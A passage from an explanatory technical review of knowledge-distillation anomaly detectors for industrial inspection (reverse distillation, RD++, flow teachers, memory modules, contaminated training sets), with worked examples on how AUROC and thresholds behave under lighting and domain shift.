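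Without skip connections, the student has to reconstruct edges and texture from deep features that retain little of either, so the bottleneck includes the fusion step to add some shallow information to the code. But this step also shrinks the shallow feature maps before combining them, and Liu and colleagues argue that the lost detail causes mismatches on defect-free parts and therefore false alarms. A detector without skip connections may thus leak less information about anomalies to the student but produce a noisier anomaly map.

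Several later detectors bring back the skip connections but restrict what they pass. Liu and colleagues paste artificial defects onto normal images and train the student to restore the normal features. With this training, plain skip connections raised image AUROC from 0.987 to 0.990. Restricted connections, which pass less information wherever a deeper layer already shows a mismatch, raised it to 0.992. Pixel-level average precision, which is more sensitive to false alarms when defects are small, fell from 0.718 to 0.711 with the plain connections and rose to 0.724 with the restricted ones. These results fit Deng and Li's concern about leaks, though the differences are small.

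*SK-RD4AD* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) links teacher layers to student layers at a different depth, so that the student can't just copy its target. It reports a gain of about 1 point on MVTec AD and much larger gains on other datasets. *ESC-DRKD* (2025) applies skip connections to medical images and reports an average AUROC gain of more than 3 points over earlier detectors on five datasets. Both detectors also differ from Deng and Li's original design in other ways, so their results don't show that ordinary skip connections could be added to that design without harm.

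### Results on MVTec AD

Deng and Li trained a separate detector for each of the 15 categories (ten objects and five textures), making 200 passes through the training images. The average image AUROC was 0.985, the pixel AUROC 0.978 and the region overlap 0.939. Image AUROC ranged from 0.950 for cables to 1.0 for metal nuts.

Unlike STFPM's results, these have held up well in reruns. Liu and colleagues retrained the detector and got 0.988, 0.980 and 0.947. Guo and colleagues (2023) report that training can still be unstable, with spikes in the loss and dips in performance even when using the official code. A run that ends during a dip will look worse than it should.

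Deng and Li's results tables don't include STFPM, but their version with a ResNet-18 teacher allows a fairer comparison than their main result.

| Detector | Teacher | Image AUROC | Pixel AUROC | Region overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | ResNet-18 | 0.955 | 0.970 | 0.921 |
| Reverse distillation | ResNet-18 | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.912 |
| Reverse distillation | ResNet-50 | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.931 |
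| Reverse distillation | WideResNet50 | 0.985 | 0.978 | 0.939 |

With the same teacher, reverse distillation is better at detecting which images contain a defect but no better at locating it. It achieves higher region overlap only with larger teachers. The 2.4-point gap in image AUROC can't be attributed to the reversed student alone, because the figures come from different papers with different training settings.

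The design was also fast and used little memory by 2022 standards. On an Intel i7 CPU, it took 0.31 seconds per image and 352 MB of memory, compared with 0.95 seconds and 3,800 MB for PaDiM.

Reverse distillation performs better than STFPM when one detector has to cover every product. Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a single reverse-distillation model on all 15 categories and measured an average image AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.78 for Barusco and colleagues' STFPM student. However, the score for bottles fell sharply, from 1.0 to 0.799. The 2025 detector by Guo and colleagues has since surpassed Deng and Li's results, reaching 0.999 with one model for all categories. It keeps their basic layout but uses a vision Transformer, a newer kind of image network, as its teacher, and changes the bottleneck and reconstruction loss.

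### What each part contributes

Deng and Li tested the bottleneck in three versions. The first passes the teacher's features through the pretrained fourth block of the same network. The second replaces that block with the trainable embedding, and the third adds the fusion step.

| Bottleneck | Image AUROC | Pixel AUROC | Region overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained block | 0.960 | 0.969 | 0.912 |
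| Trainable embedding | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.924 |
| Trainable embedding and fusion | 0.985 | 0.978 | 0.939 |

The paper attributes the low AUROC in the first row to anomaly features in the output of the pretrained block, which was trained for ImageNet classification, not to summarize one product. Training the block on normal images helps, but these figures don't show why, because AUROC rises whether the detector restores anomalies less well or good parts better. The second explanation seems more likely for the fusion step, which gives the bottleneck more detail without making the code smaller. Varying the size of the code would test the compression argument more directly, but the paper's ablations don't do that.

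Deng and Li also scored images with fewer maps. The map from the first block alone had an image AUROC of 0.901, against 0.975 for the second and 0.972 for the third. The second and third together reached 0.980, and adding the first raised this to 0.985. In STFPM, adding the shallowest block to the next one lowered image AUROC by almost 7 points. The smoothing may partly explain why the shallow map doesn't lower AUROC here, but this comparison also includes the deeper third map.

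### The misplaced transistors

Localization is worse on transistors. Their image AUROC is 0.967, but pixel AUROC is only 0.925 and region overlap only 0.780. STFPM and the detector from *Uninformed Students* also had trouble with this category.

Deng and Li trace the problem to pictures in which the transistor is out of place. Their detector marks only where the transistor now lies, while the annotators also marked where it should have been. A detector can identify that second area only from its surroundings, because the transistor is missing there. Deng and Li therefore call for features that capture more context, and two further results support this. Scoring with the third block alone, whose vectors cover wider patches, raised the pixel AUROC to 0.973. Shrinking the pictures to 128 by 128 pixels, so that each vector covers more of the scene, raised it to 0.976. But the smaller pictures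 lowered the image AUROC for screws from 0.970 to 0.911, presumably because fine defects disappear.

A missing or misplaced part is a logical anomaly, in which each piece may look sound but the arrangement is wrong. *Contextual Affinity Distillation* (Zhang, Suganuma and Okatani, 2024) counts only 37 such images, all of cables, capsules or transistors, among MVTec AD's 1,258 anomalous images, so the dataset's average barely reflects performance on this kind of defect. On MVTec LOCO, which has many more logical anomalies, Guo and colleagues (2023) list an image AUROC for reverse distillation of 0.880 on dents, scratches and similar damage, but only 0.694 on logical anomalies. Disagreement over where to draw the marked region therefore does not fully explain the transistor result.

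### Detecting a new class

Deng and Li also ran the usual new-class test, treating one class of a classification dataset as normal and the rest as anomalies. Because the whole object is unfamiliar in this test, they scored each image by the sum of its anomaly map over all positions instead of the maximum. The table compares their AUROC with that of Salehi and colleagues' student-teacher detector, where Deng and Li report both.

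| Dataset | Reverse distillation | Salehi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.950 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.865 | 0.845 |
| Caltech-256 (photographs of objects) | 0.999 | not reported |

The improvement over the older detector is at most 2 points. CIFAR-10 is the hardest of the four datasets, and Deng and Li describe it as challenging because its natural objects are so diverse. If the normal class is varied, as with photographs of different dogs against different backgrounds, the student has to learn to restore a wide range of features, some of which will also occur in pictures of cats. The near-perfect result on Caltech-256 therefore doesn't carry over to other photographs, and none of the four results measures how well the detector finds a small flaw in a familiar object.

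Switching from the maximum to the sum changes which anomalies get high scores. A short scratch can set the maximum but barely changes the sum, while a foreign object raises the sum because it causes mismatch over a large area. Guo and colleagues (2023) made a similar switch for a skin-disease dataset in which the normal and anomalous images show different kinds of lesion. They used the mean of the map, which ranks images the same way as the sum when all maps have the same size, and reverse distillation reached an AUROC of 0.851. Someone setting up the detector has to choose the rule before seeing any anomalies. If the lighting changes during inspection, many slight mismatches across a defect-free part can add up to a higher score than a deep scratch would produce.

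## Anomalies missed because the student copies too well

A student-teacher detector can miss a defect when the student matches the teacher's features on it, even if the lighting, camera and product are unchanged from training. The training loss doesn't prevent this because it covers only normal images, so the student's output for a scratch depends on how it extrapolates.

Suppose the teacher computes $2x$ and the student trains only on values of $x$ between 0 and 1. If the student is also a straight line, only $2x$ gives zero loss, so the student matches the teacher as exactly at $x = 10$ as at $x = 0.5$. A student that can output only multiples of $\sin(x/2)$ could learn $4\sin(x/2)$, which stays within 0.09 of the teacher over the training range but gives about −3.8 at $x = 10$, where the teacher gives 20. The sine student copies the teacher less accurately, but it is the better anomaly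 detector because this large difference shows that $x = 10$ is unfamiliar.

Rudolph, Wehrbein and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection*, compared small teacher and student networks that take a single number as input. When both had one hidden layer, their outputs stayed close both inside and outside the training range. A student with three hidden layers matched the teacher inside that range but diverged outside it. They conclude, as Deng and Li did, that similar teacher and student architectures give anomalies undesirably low scores.

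### An invertible teacher and an ordinary student

The teacher can also be at fault. An ordinary network may map two different inputs to the same output, and if a defect leaves the teacher's features unchanged, the student has nothing to get wrong. Rudolph and colleagues therefore use a normalizing flow as the teacher, a network made entirely of invertible steps. Each step splits its input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and uses one half to rescale and shift the other:

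$$y_2 = x_2 \cdot e^{s(x_1)} + t(x_1)$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the outputs of a small network. Anyone who knows $x_1$ and $y_2$ can recover $x_2$ by subtracting $t(x_1)$ and dividing by $e^{s(x_1)}$. Another step changes $x_1$ in the same way. Since every step is reversible, two different inputs never produce the same output.

The flow's input is not the picture but a feature map from EfficientNet-B5, a network pretrained on ImageNet. Unlike the teachers described so far, the flow itself trains on the normal images, before the student does. Its loss for an input $x$ with output $z$ is

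$$\frac{\|z\|^2}{2} - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term pulls the outputs towards zero, and the second prevents the flow from squeezing all inputs together to achieve this. The flow's weights then stay fixed while the student, an ordinary convolutional network, learns to match the flow's output at every position. The squared distance between the two outputs is the anomaly score.

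Invertibility guarantees only that the flow's outputs for a good nut and a scratched one differ, and the difference may be very small. But if EfficientNet's features don't capture the scratch, the flow has no difference to preserve.

Earlier detectors used a flow without a student and treated a low likelihood as a sign of an anomaly. Rudolph and colleagues argue that the student corrects some of the flow's errors. If the flow gives a good but unusual part a low likelihood, the student can still predict the flow's output, so the anomaly score stays low. The student will probably predict the wrong output for a defect, which raises the score even when the flow gives that defect a high likelihood.

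On MVTec AD, the average image AUROC was 0.992, compared with 0.954 for their own implementation of STFPM. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because they used larger images (768 by 768 pixels) and a different pretrained network. The detector was worse at locating defects than at detecting them. Its pixel AUROC was 0.950, below the 0.970 that Wang and colleagues reported for STFPM, and its anomaly map has only 24 by 24 positions.

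Rudolph and colleagues ran a fairer test on MVTec 3D-AD, a dataset of ten product types that pairs each photograph with a depth scan. They kept the flow as the teacher and changed only the student. The table shows image AUROC.

| Student | Photographs | Depth scans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the flow's likelihood alone) | 0.698 | 0.822 | 0.909 |
| Flow with the teacher's architecture | 0.760 | 0.818 | 0.889 |
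| Flow with twice as many steps | 0.767 | 0.818 | 0.927 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.880 | 0.833 | 0.937 |

An invertible teacher is not enough on its own, since every row of the ablation has one and the scores still differ. On photographs, the ordinary student scored 12 points higher than the student that shared the teacher's architecture, but on depth scans it scored only 1.5 points higher. The ablation has no ordinary teacher, so it doesn't show how much invertibility contributes.

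The results also suggest that a student need not be small. With both photographs and depth scans as input, the student had 82.6 million parameters and the teacher had 3.8 million. Deepening the student from one block to four raised AUROC from 0.928 to 0.937, and more blocks brought little or no further gain.

Even with this pairing, the student can match the teacher on unfamiliar data. *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a small network trained to reproduce a flow's anomaly scores for particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. On four kinds of new-physics signal absent from its training data, the student matched the flow's scores about as closely as on ordinary collisions, with 325 times fewer parameters. Close agreement is desirable in this application, because the student is meant to be a fast copy of the flow. Its task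 is also easier than that of an image-based student, since it learns one number per collision rather than a vector for every image position. Still, the result shows that an ordinary network can follow a flow outside the training data.

### Three repairs to reverse distillation

Reverse distillation pairs two different architectures, but its student can still restore a scratch if the code preserves it. In their detector, RD++, Tien and colleagues try to remove the scratch from the teacher's features before they reach the bottleneck. RD++ passes each of the teacher's three feature maps through a few extra trainable layers, called projection layers. During training, it also makes a damaged copy of each normal image by adding simplex noise, a smooth, cloudy random pattern, to a random rectangle.

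Three additional losses train the projection layers. A compactness loss pulls the projected features of different normal images together. A reconstruction loss makes the projected features of the damaged copy match those of the clean image. A contrast loss pushes the projected features of the clean image away from the teacher's unprojected features of the damaged copy.

RD++ raised image AUROC on MVTec AD from 0.985 to 0.994 and region overlap from 0.939 to 0.950. Almost all of the image AUROC gain came from the compactness loss, which uses only normal images and raised the score to 0.993 by itself. Adding the contrast loss did not change the score, and adding the reconstruction loss, which is meant to suppress anomalies, raised it by 0.001.

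Tien and colleagues also cite the distances between the codes of anomalous and normal images as evidence of suppression. The variance of these distances fell from 2.235 with reverse distillation to 0.239 with RD++. However, the codes of normal images also moved closer to one another, so the lower variance could mean that RD++ shrinks all codes rather than removing anomalies in particular.

The gain is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues retrained both detectors in the same environment and got image AUROCs of 0.988 and 0.990, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Tien and colleagues had reported a difference of one percentage point.

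In *Remembering Normality*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that reverse distillation both misses anomalies and flags normal details. It missed the defect in a cable lacking one of its three inner wires, because the student's features there were too close to the teacher's. It also flagged dust on a zipper and fine texture on a bottle, although the training images contained similar patterns. They call these failures "normality forgetting" and add a memory to three stages of the student.

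Each memory holds 50 pairs of vectors, a key and a value $v_l$ in each pair. At position $j$, the module compares the student's vector with every key, turns the similarities into weights $w_{l,j}$ that are positive and sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

$$\bar F_j = \sum_{l} w_{l,j}\, v_l$$

A separate loss trains the values so that weighted averages of them reproduce the teacher's features for randomly chosen normal images. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the two numbers in a good nut's feature vector are always equal. If the stored values are $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, every weighted average of them also has two equal numbers, so the memory can't output the scratch's vector $(3,1)$. But the next stage of the student receives the original vector as well as the recalled one, so information about the scratch can still get through.

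The memory seems to have the intended effect. On cables and toothbrushes, it moved the features of anomalous images closer to the average normal features, and it moved them further than those of good images. Image AUROC rose on all five datasets that Gu and colleagues tried.

| Dataset | Reverse distillation | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| VisA (12 kinds of object) | 0.960 | 0.976 |
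| MPDD (painted metal parts) | 0.927 | 0.954 |
| MVTec 3D-AD (photographs only) | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| Eyecandies (computer-generated sweets) | 0.840 | 0.867 |

The stored vectors account for 0.7 of the 1.2 points gained on MVTec AD, since Gu and colleagues measured 0.989 with no vectors in the memory. The memory also raised the image AUROC of a detector with a non-reversed student, modelled on that of Salehi and colleagues, from 0.975 to 0.987.

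Liu and colleagues, who doubt that the bottleneck filters out anomalies at all, change the teacher as well as the student. They keep a fixed copy of the pretrained teacher, which they call the expert, and train the teacher itself. They create artificial defects by pasting irregular patches of unrelated texture onto normal images. The teacher learns to match the expert's features for the clean image outside the patches and to produce different features inside them.

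Training only the student to restore the normal features had almost no effect. Image AUROC went from 0.988 to 0.986, and pixel-level average precision from 0.610 to 0.616. Training the teacher too raised average precision to 0.718, while image AUROC was 0.987. Many of the defective regions that reverse distillation misses may therefore be ones where the teacher's features barely differ from normal, so stopping the student from copying them would not help.

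### The cost of artificial defects

RD++, the expert network and the detector in *A Masked Reverse Knowledge Distillation Method Incorporating Global and Local Information* (2025) all rely on synthetic anomalies. The last of these covers random patches of a normal image and trains the student to restore the features of the uncovered original. All three methods teach the student not to copy its input, which ordinary training does not do, but only for the kinds of damage that their synthetic anomalies imitate.

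How well this works depends on the product. Without its skip connections, the expert network raised pixel-level average precision from 0.555 to 0.636 on BTAD, another industrial dataset, but lowered it from 0.470 to 0.458 on MPDD's metal parts. For RD++, image AUROC on MVTec AD ranged from 0.990 to 0.994 depending on the noise strength. The differences are small, but a factory with no defect images could not find the best setting. Tien and colleagues also point out that noise in random places may not suit medical images well, because some abnormalities occur only in certain parts of the body. A collapsed lung, for example, shows mostly along the lung's border.

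In *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*, Park, Seo and Kim (2025) tested this dependence in GeneralAD, a detector that learns to tell normal features from artificially distorted ones. They compared three ways of distorting the features. On MVTec AD the choice hardly mattered, with image AUROCs from 0.989 to 0.992. On CIFAR-10, where the anomalies are new classes, AUROCs ranged from 0.932 to 0.993, and distorting every patch of the image worked best. The user therefore has to guess whether anomalies will be small flaws or different objects.

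GeneralAD's AUROC on MVTec AD fell to 0.568 when one model covered all 15 categories. Park and colleagues blame its synthetic anomalies, but that explanation is doubtful because the same change lowered GeneralAD's score by only 2.5 points on MVTec LOCO and 6 on VisA. Its AUROC for bottles was also 0.258, far below chance, and a failed training run would produce similar figures.

The flow teacher, the memory and dropout in the bottleneck all work without artificial defects. *Dinomaly* (2024) recommends dropout on the grounds that hand-crafted anomalies may not carry over to other domains, datasets and methods. Dropout disturbs the features during training, as artificial defects do, but without anyone having to decide what a defect looks like.

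### Unlabelled defects among the training images

So far the training images have all been normal, but in a factory a few defective parts may slip in unnoticed. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's features for defects as well. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who also developed the expert network, study this case in *Isolating to Harness*. They moved defective test images from MVTec AD into the training set until it was 10% contaminated. They then tested each detector twice, once with the moved images left out of the test set and once with them put back. The table shows image AUROC.

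| Detector | New defects only | Defects from training included |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse distillation | 0.972 | 0.708 |
| RD++ | 0.978 | 0.778 |
| *Dinomaly* | 0.989 | 0.704 |
| Cross-division distillation, based on reverse distillation | 0.984 | 0.971 |
| Cross-division distillation, based on *Dinomaly* | 0.992 | 0.983 |

Reverse distillation detects new defects surprisingly well. A student that has learned to copy some scratches doesn't automatically copy others. But it fails almost completely on the defects it saw in training. These make up roughly 30% of the anomalies in the fuller test, and the average could be as low as 0.708 only if most of them received lower anomaly scores than good parts the student had never seen. RD++ does little better, even though it is designed to keep anomalies from the student.

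Cross-division distillation relies on the fact that learning to copy the teacher's features for one defect doesn't teach a student to copy them for another. In a pilot experiment, Liu and colleagues split a contaminated training set in two and trained a separate student on each half. Each student reproduced the teacher's features for the defects in its own half. For defects in the other half, it produced features close to normal ones, even when both halves contained the same type of defect.

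The full method trains a final student, the only one it keeps, in repeated rounds:

1. Rank the training images by how well the current final student matches the teacher on them, and treat the best matches, up to half of the set, as probably normal.
2. Divide the other images at random into two or three groups, and add the probably normal images to every group.
3. Train one student on each group.
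4. For each image, take features from a student that trained on a different group, and train the final student to produce those features instead of the teacher's.
5. Train the final student on the teacher's own features for the probably normal images.

If a scratched nut is in one group, the final student therefore learns from a student that never trained on that scratch and probably reconstructs an undamaged nut. A basic version, with random groups and features borrowed between them, raised AUROC in the fuller test from 0.708 to 0.963. On new defects alone, it lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.972 to 0.967, but the remaining steps made up for that loss.

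The method had a similar effect on other datasets. On VisA with 5% contamination, it raised AUROC in the fuller test from 0.656 to 0.936. On the photographs in MVTec 3D-AD with 10% contamination, AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.818. Training takes about five times as long as for reverse distillation (45 minutes instead of 9 for bottles), but inspection uses only the final student.

This approach is weakest when a defect recurs in nearly identical form. If a worn tool leaves the same mark on many nuts, several groups will contain it, and every student may learn to copy it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and, in a simplified test with 40% contamination, compared grouping defects by type with assigning them at random. Random assignment lowered the average of their three measures by only about 0.5%. However, defects of the same type in MVTec AD still vary considerably, so the test provides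 little evidence about exact repeats.

### One detector for many kinds of image

*Dinomaly* argues that a student covering many products is more likely to restore anomalous features too. *BoRAD* (2026) describes the trade-off in restricting the student: a code with too much capacity lets anomalies through, while one with too little merges the different kinds of normal image.

The trade-off is severe when the normal images show unrelated objects. Park and colleagues treated five of CIFAR-10's ten classes as normal and the other five as anomalies, and averaged the results over four such splits. Reverse distillation had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, whereas Deng and Li had reported 0.865 with a single normal class. Replacing its teacher with DINOv2, a vision Transformer pretrained without labels, raised the AUROC to 0.747.

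Park and colleagues' detector pairs a DINOv2 teacher with two students. One is a decoder that follows *Dinomaly*'s design and reconstructs the teacher's features patch by patch. The other is an encoder with the teacher's architecture, which takes the whole image as input and learns to match only the teacher's class tokens, the vectors that summarize the image at each layer. The image score combines both students' mismatches with the teacher, but counts only the last layer's class token for the encoder. A single model covers all the normal classes in a dataset.

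| Student | MVTec AD | MVTec LOCO | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder only | 0.996 | 0.825 | 0.710 |
| Encoder only | 0.966 | 0.792 | 0.977 |
| Both | 0.997 | 0.861 | 0.978 |

The decoder is better at finding small defects, while the encoder is far better at recognizing new classes. Combining them helps most on MVTec LOCO, which contains both damaged parts and wrong arrangements. The combined detector is larger and slower.

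The encoder is the better student for detecting new classes, even though it has the teacher's architecture and receives the same image. This complicates Rudolph and colleagues' initial diagnosis, which implies that such a student should be a poor anomaly detector. Park and colleagues attribute the result to the training target, because one vector per layer gives the student much less to imitate than one vector per patch. When they trained the encoder on patch vectors instead, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 dropped from 0.978 to 0.940. How readily a student copies the teacher therefore depends on what it has to match as well as on its architecture.

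Park and colleagues ran the same kind of test on three other datasets. The two-student detector scored 0.923 on CIFAR-100, 0.873 on View (photographs of landscapes and streets) and 0.883 on Fashion-MNIST, where GeneralAD did better (0.924). In each test, the normal and anomalous classes came from the same dataset. The paper reports no results on OpenOOD, a standard OOD detection benchmark that also draws unfamiliar images from other datasets.

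Class splits can be a poor substitute for such a benchmark. *Testing the Test* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, simple raw-pixel detectors score well above chance on some anomalous classes and below chance on others. It concludes that when normal and anomalous classes overlap this much, the AUROC reflects the relative positions of the chosen classes and is not evidence of a general ability to detect OOD images. This warning may apply less strongly to the 0.978, because DINOv2's features separate the classes much better than raw pixels do.

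## How scores are compared across test sets

The AUROCs in the last three sections compare normal images and anomalies made under the same conditions. When a test also includes shifted images, the experimenter must choose which images to compare. One option is to rank anomalies against normal images within the shifted set, and another is to pool the source and shifted images before ranking. A third is to test whether shifted normal images score higher than source normal images, as an input monitor requires. The same detector scores can give a good result on one of these comparisons and a bad result on another.

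### One set of scores, three answers

Suppose an inspector sets the threshold at 0.20 under the usual lamp, where it perfectly separates good nuts from scratched ones, and then the lamp changes. The table gives the original image scores and two invented outcomes of the change.

| Lamp | Good nuts | Scratched nuts |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 | 0.30, 0.35 |
| New, every score up by 0.15 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.29, 0.31 | 0.45, 0.50 |
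| New, order scrambled | 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.20, 0.40 |

In the second row, both scratched nuts score higher than all four good ones, so the AUROC within the shifted set stays at 1.0. Pooling the first two rows gives eight good nuts and four scratched ones, or 32 pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order, because the scratched nut at 0.30 under the usual lamp scores lower than the good nut at 0.31 under the new one. The pooled AUROC is 31/32, or about 0.97. But all four good nuts under the new lamp score above 0.20 and trigger false alarms. The same score is a perfect shift detector here, because every good nut under the new lamp scores higher than every good nut under the usual one.

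In the third row, the scratched nut at 0.20 scores higher than one good nut, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than three. The scratched nut therefore scores higher in four of the eight scratched-good pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Three of the four good nuts raise an alarm, and one of the two scratched nuts doesn't. The score still detects the shift well, with an AUROC of 15/16.

The inspector sees many false alarms in both cases. Raising the threshold to 0.40 completely fixes the first case, but no threshold separates normal from anomalous images when the scores are scrambled. The AUROC within the shifted set distinguishes the two cases, so it is useful for diagnosis even though it doesn't show the false alarms.

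The pooled AUROC is harder to interpret because it averages four comparisons:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \frac{m_a}{M}\,\frac{n_b}{N}\,A_{ab}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ can each be the source or the shifted set, and $A_{ab}$ is the AUROC of the anomalies in set $a$ against the normal images in set $b$. Set $a$ contributes $m_a$ of the $M$ anomalies, and set $b$ contributes $n_b$ of the $N$ normal images. When every score in the shifted set rises by 0.15, only the AUROC of source anomalies against shifted normal images falls, to 7/8. A rise of 0.30 would reduce it to zero and the pooled AUROC to 0.75, and a larger rise would not reduce the pooled AUROC further. If only a tenth of the anomalies and a tenth of the normal images came from the shifted set, the pooled AUROC would never drop below 0.91. The pooled AUROC therefore depends on the mix of images as well as on the detector.

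### How benchmarks label shifted images

Researchers have disagreed about whether a shifted normal image should count as normal. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the first OOD detection work to consider covariate shift counted all such images as OOD, while later benchmarks counted them all as in-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) follows the later convention on the grounds that a blurry dog is still a dog. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduced this kind of test, criticizes earlier benchmarks for either leaving shifted images out or treating them as OOD. A compromise, called failure detection, counts a shifted image as in-distribution only if the classifier behind the detector classifies it correctly, so the correct label also depends on the classifier. The choice of label matters for every OOD detector tested in *ImageNet-OOD*, because they all react to covariate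 shift.

Tests of anomaly detectors under shift often compare scores within each set. Cao, Zhu and Pang define their goal over source and shifted images together, but their tables give a separate AUROC for each set. A detector with the scores in the first two rows above would get an AUROC of 1.0 on both sets but fail to meet that goal. Their histograms show that, with houses as the normal class, reverse distillation gives many houses in an unfamiliar style scores that overlap with those of anomalies.

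In *Renormaly*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) likewise calculate AUROC within each of 23 sets of industrial images, 19 of them shifted, and average the results. A high average means that the detector can rank defects under each set of conditions, but a single threshold may not work for all of them.

### Thresholds set before the shift

A factory that has only good parts to calibrate with must set the threshold from their scores. Jie Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates how many good parts are needed to keep the false-positive rate, the share of normal images that raise an alarm, at or below a target $\alpha$.

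The factory scores $m$ good parts that the detector didn't train on, sorts the scores and uses the $r$-th lowest as the threshold. The false-positive rate meets the target if at least $m-r+1$ of these scores come from the top $\alpha$ share of all normal scores. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution. Adding up the chances of every sufficient number $k$ gives the probability of meeting the target, so one picks the smallest $r$ for which

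$$\sum_{k=m-r+1}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\,\alpha^k (1-\alpha)^{m-k} \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

where $1-\delta$ is the desired confidence. With 150 good parts, a target of 10% and 95% confidence, the threshold is the 142nd lowest score, which is the ninth highest. On average, 15 of the 150 scores should come from the top 10%, and the chance of getting fewer than nine is about 3%.

Lower false-positive targets require many more images. To guarantee a rate of 1% with the same confidence, the factory needs at least 299 good parts, because the chance that none of them scores in the top 1% of good parts is $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%. The largest category in MVTec AD has 391 training images, so holding back 299 would leave only 92 for training.

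Jie Deng applied this rule to three detectors that use pretrained features, though not to STFPM or reverse distillation. The images show real production defects photographed with three optical setups. In one setup, a detector based on DINOv2 had an AUROC of 0.974 but detected only 70.7% of small point defects, with a false-positive rate of 6.8%. The AUROC also covers other types of defect, so it and the detection rate don't describe quite the same images. Still, across three random splits of the normal images, the share of point defects detected ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, while the AUROC varied by only about 0.006.

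The guarantee also assumes that the images' scores are independent and that later normal images follow the same distribution as the 150 used to set the threshold, so it doesn't cover domain shift. In the invented example, the false-positive rate rises from 0 to 100% under the new lamp with no change in the AUROC.

Some experiments report the false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate, such as 95% of anomalies caught. This is closer to what an inspector wants to know than AUROC, but experimenters usually find the threshold using the labelled test set, so the threshold can change when the images shift. For the scores raised by 0.15, a threshold of 0.40 catches both scratched nuts under the new lamp with no false alarms. Catching all four scratched nuts in the pooled set means flagging one good nut in eight. For the scrambled scores, catching both scratched nuts means flagging three good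 nuts in four. The false-positive rate at the threshold the inspector actually set has to be measured separately.

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, converts this measure into alarms per hour for surveillance video. The detector stores pretrained features of normal frames from one dataset and scores a new frame by its distance from the five most similar stored frames. Across four datasets and four pretrained networks, the AUROC averaged 0.704 on the dataset that supplied the normal frames and 0.499 on the others. With a threshold that catches 90% of anomalous frames, the detector raised about 26,400 false alarms an hour on the same dataset and 32,500 on the others. The second figure is about what random scores would produce, since they would flag 90% of the 36,000 frames in an hour of video at ten frames a second.

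These totals overstate the number of separate alarms, because one incident spans many frames. Changing the dataset also changes what counts as "normal", in addition to domain features such as the camera. For example, one dataset's anomalies include bicycles on a walkway, while another's include people running.

### How the anomaly map becomes a score

An image score depends on how the detector summarizes the anomaly map, and a shift affects each summary differently. In another invented example, a map of 256 by 256 pixels starts with a mismatch of 0.02 everywhere. A scratch raises 100 pixels to 0.50, a glint of light raises three pixels to 0.60, and a new lamp adds 0.01 to every pixel.

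| Image | Maximum | Sum | Mean of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good nut, usual lamp | 0.02 | 1,311 | 0.020 |
| Good nut with a glint, usual lamp | 0.60 | 1,312 | 0.023 |
| Scratched nut, usual lamp | 0.50 | 1,359 | 0.093 |
| Good nut, new lamp | 0.03 | 1,966 | 0.030 |

The new lamp hardly changes the maximum, but the maximum ranks the glint above the scratch. The glint has little effect on the sum, but the sum ranks the new lamp far above the scratch, which suits an input monitor but not inspection. The mean of the top 1% gives the scratched nut the highest score, but a scratch of only five pixels would score 0.024, less than the good nut under the new lamp.

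Wang and colleagues score an image by the maximum value in its anomaly map. Deng and Li do the same after smoothing the map, while Cao, Nghiem and colleagues use the mean of the top 1% of values. An AUROC for shifted images therefore depends on both the detector and its scoring rule.

The detector also has to combine the mismatches from its layers into one score. Suppose the mismatches at a pixel are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.20 in three layers, and a shift raises each by 0.05. The product, which STFPM uses, grows from 0.0008 to about 0.0034, or 4.2 times. The sum, which reverse distillation uses, grows from 0.34 to 0.49, or 1.4 times. With a threshold at twice the usual score, the shifted pixel would be flagged under the product but not under the sum. In practice the difference may be smaller, because products also vary more among normal images, so a threshold based on those images would be higher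 relative to the usual score.

Multiplying the layers' mismatches can also change how pixels rank when adding them wouldn't. Suppose a faint scratch has a mismatch of 0.08 in every layer, and a harmless mark has mismatches of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.20. The product puts the scratch slightly ahead, at 0.00051 against 0.00040. If every layer rises by 0.05, the harmless mark moves ahead, at 0.0038 against 0.0022. An equal rise in all layers can therefore lower the AUROC within the shifted set if the detector multiplies the mismatches. If it adds them, every pixel's score rises by the same amount and the order stays the same. This helps little here, because the sum ranks the harmless mark above the scratch even before the rise.

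Multiplying works better when the shift affects only one layer. Suppose a good nut has a mismatch of 0.02 in every layer, and the new lamp raises the mismatch in the shallowest layer to 0.22. The product is 0.00009, still well below that of the faint scratch under the usual lamp, but the sum is 0.26, above the scratch's 0.24. Neither design's results on MVTec AD show whether a real change of lamp affects one layer or all of them, so this needs to be tested by experiment.

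### Standardizing on normal images

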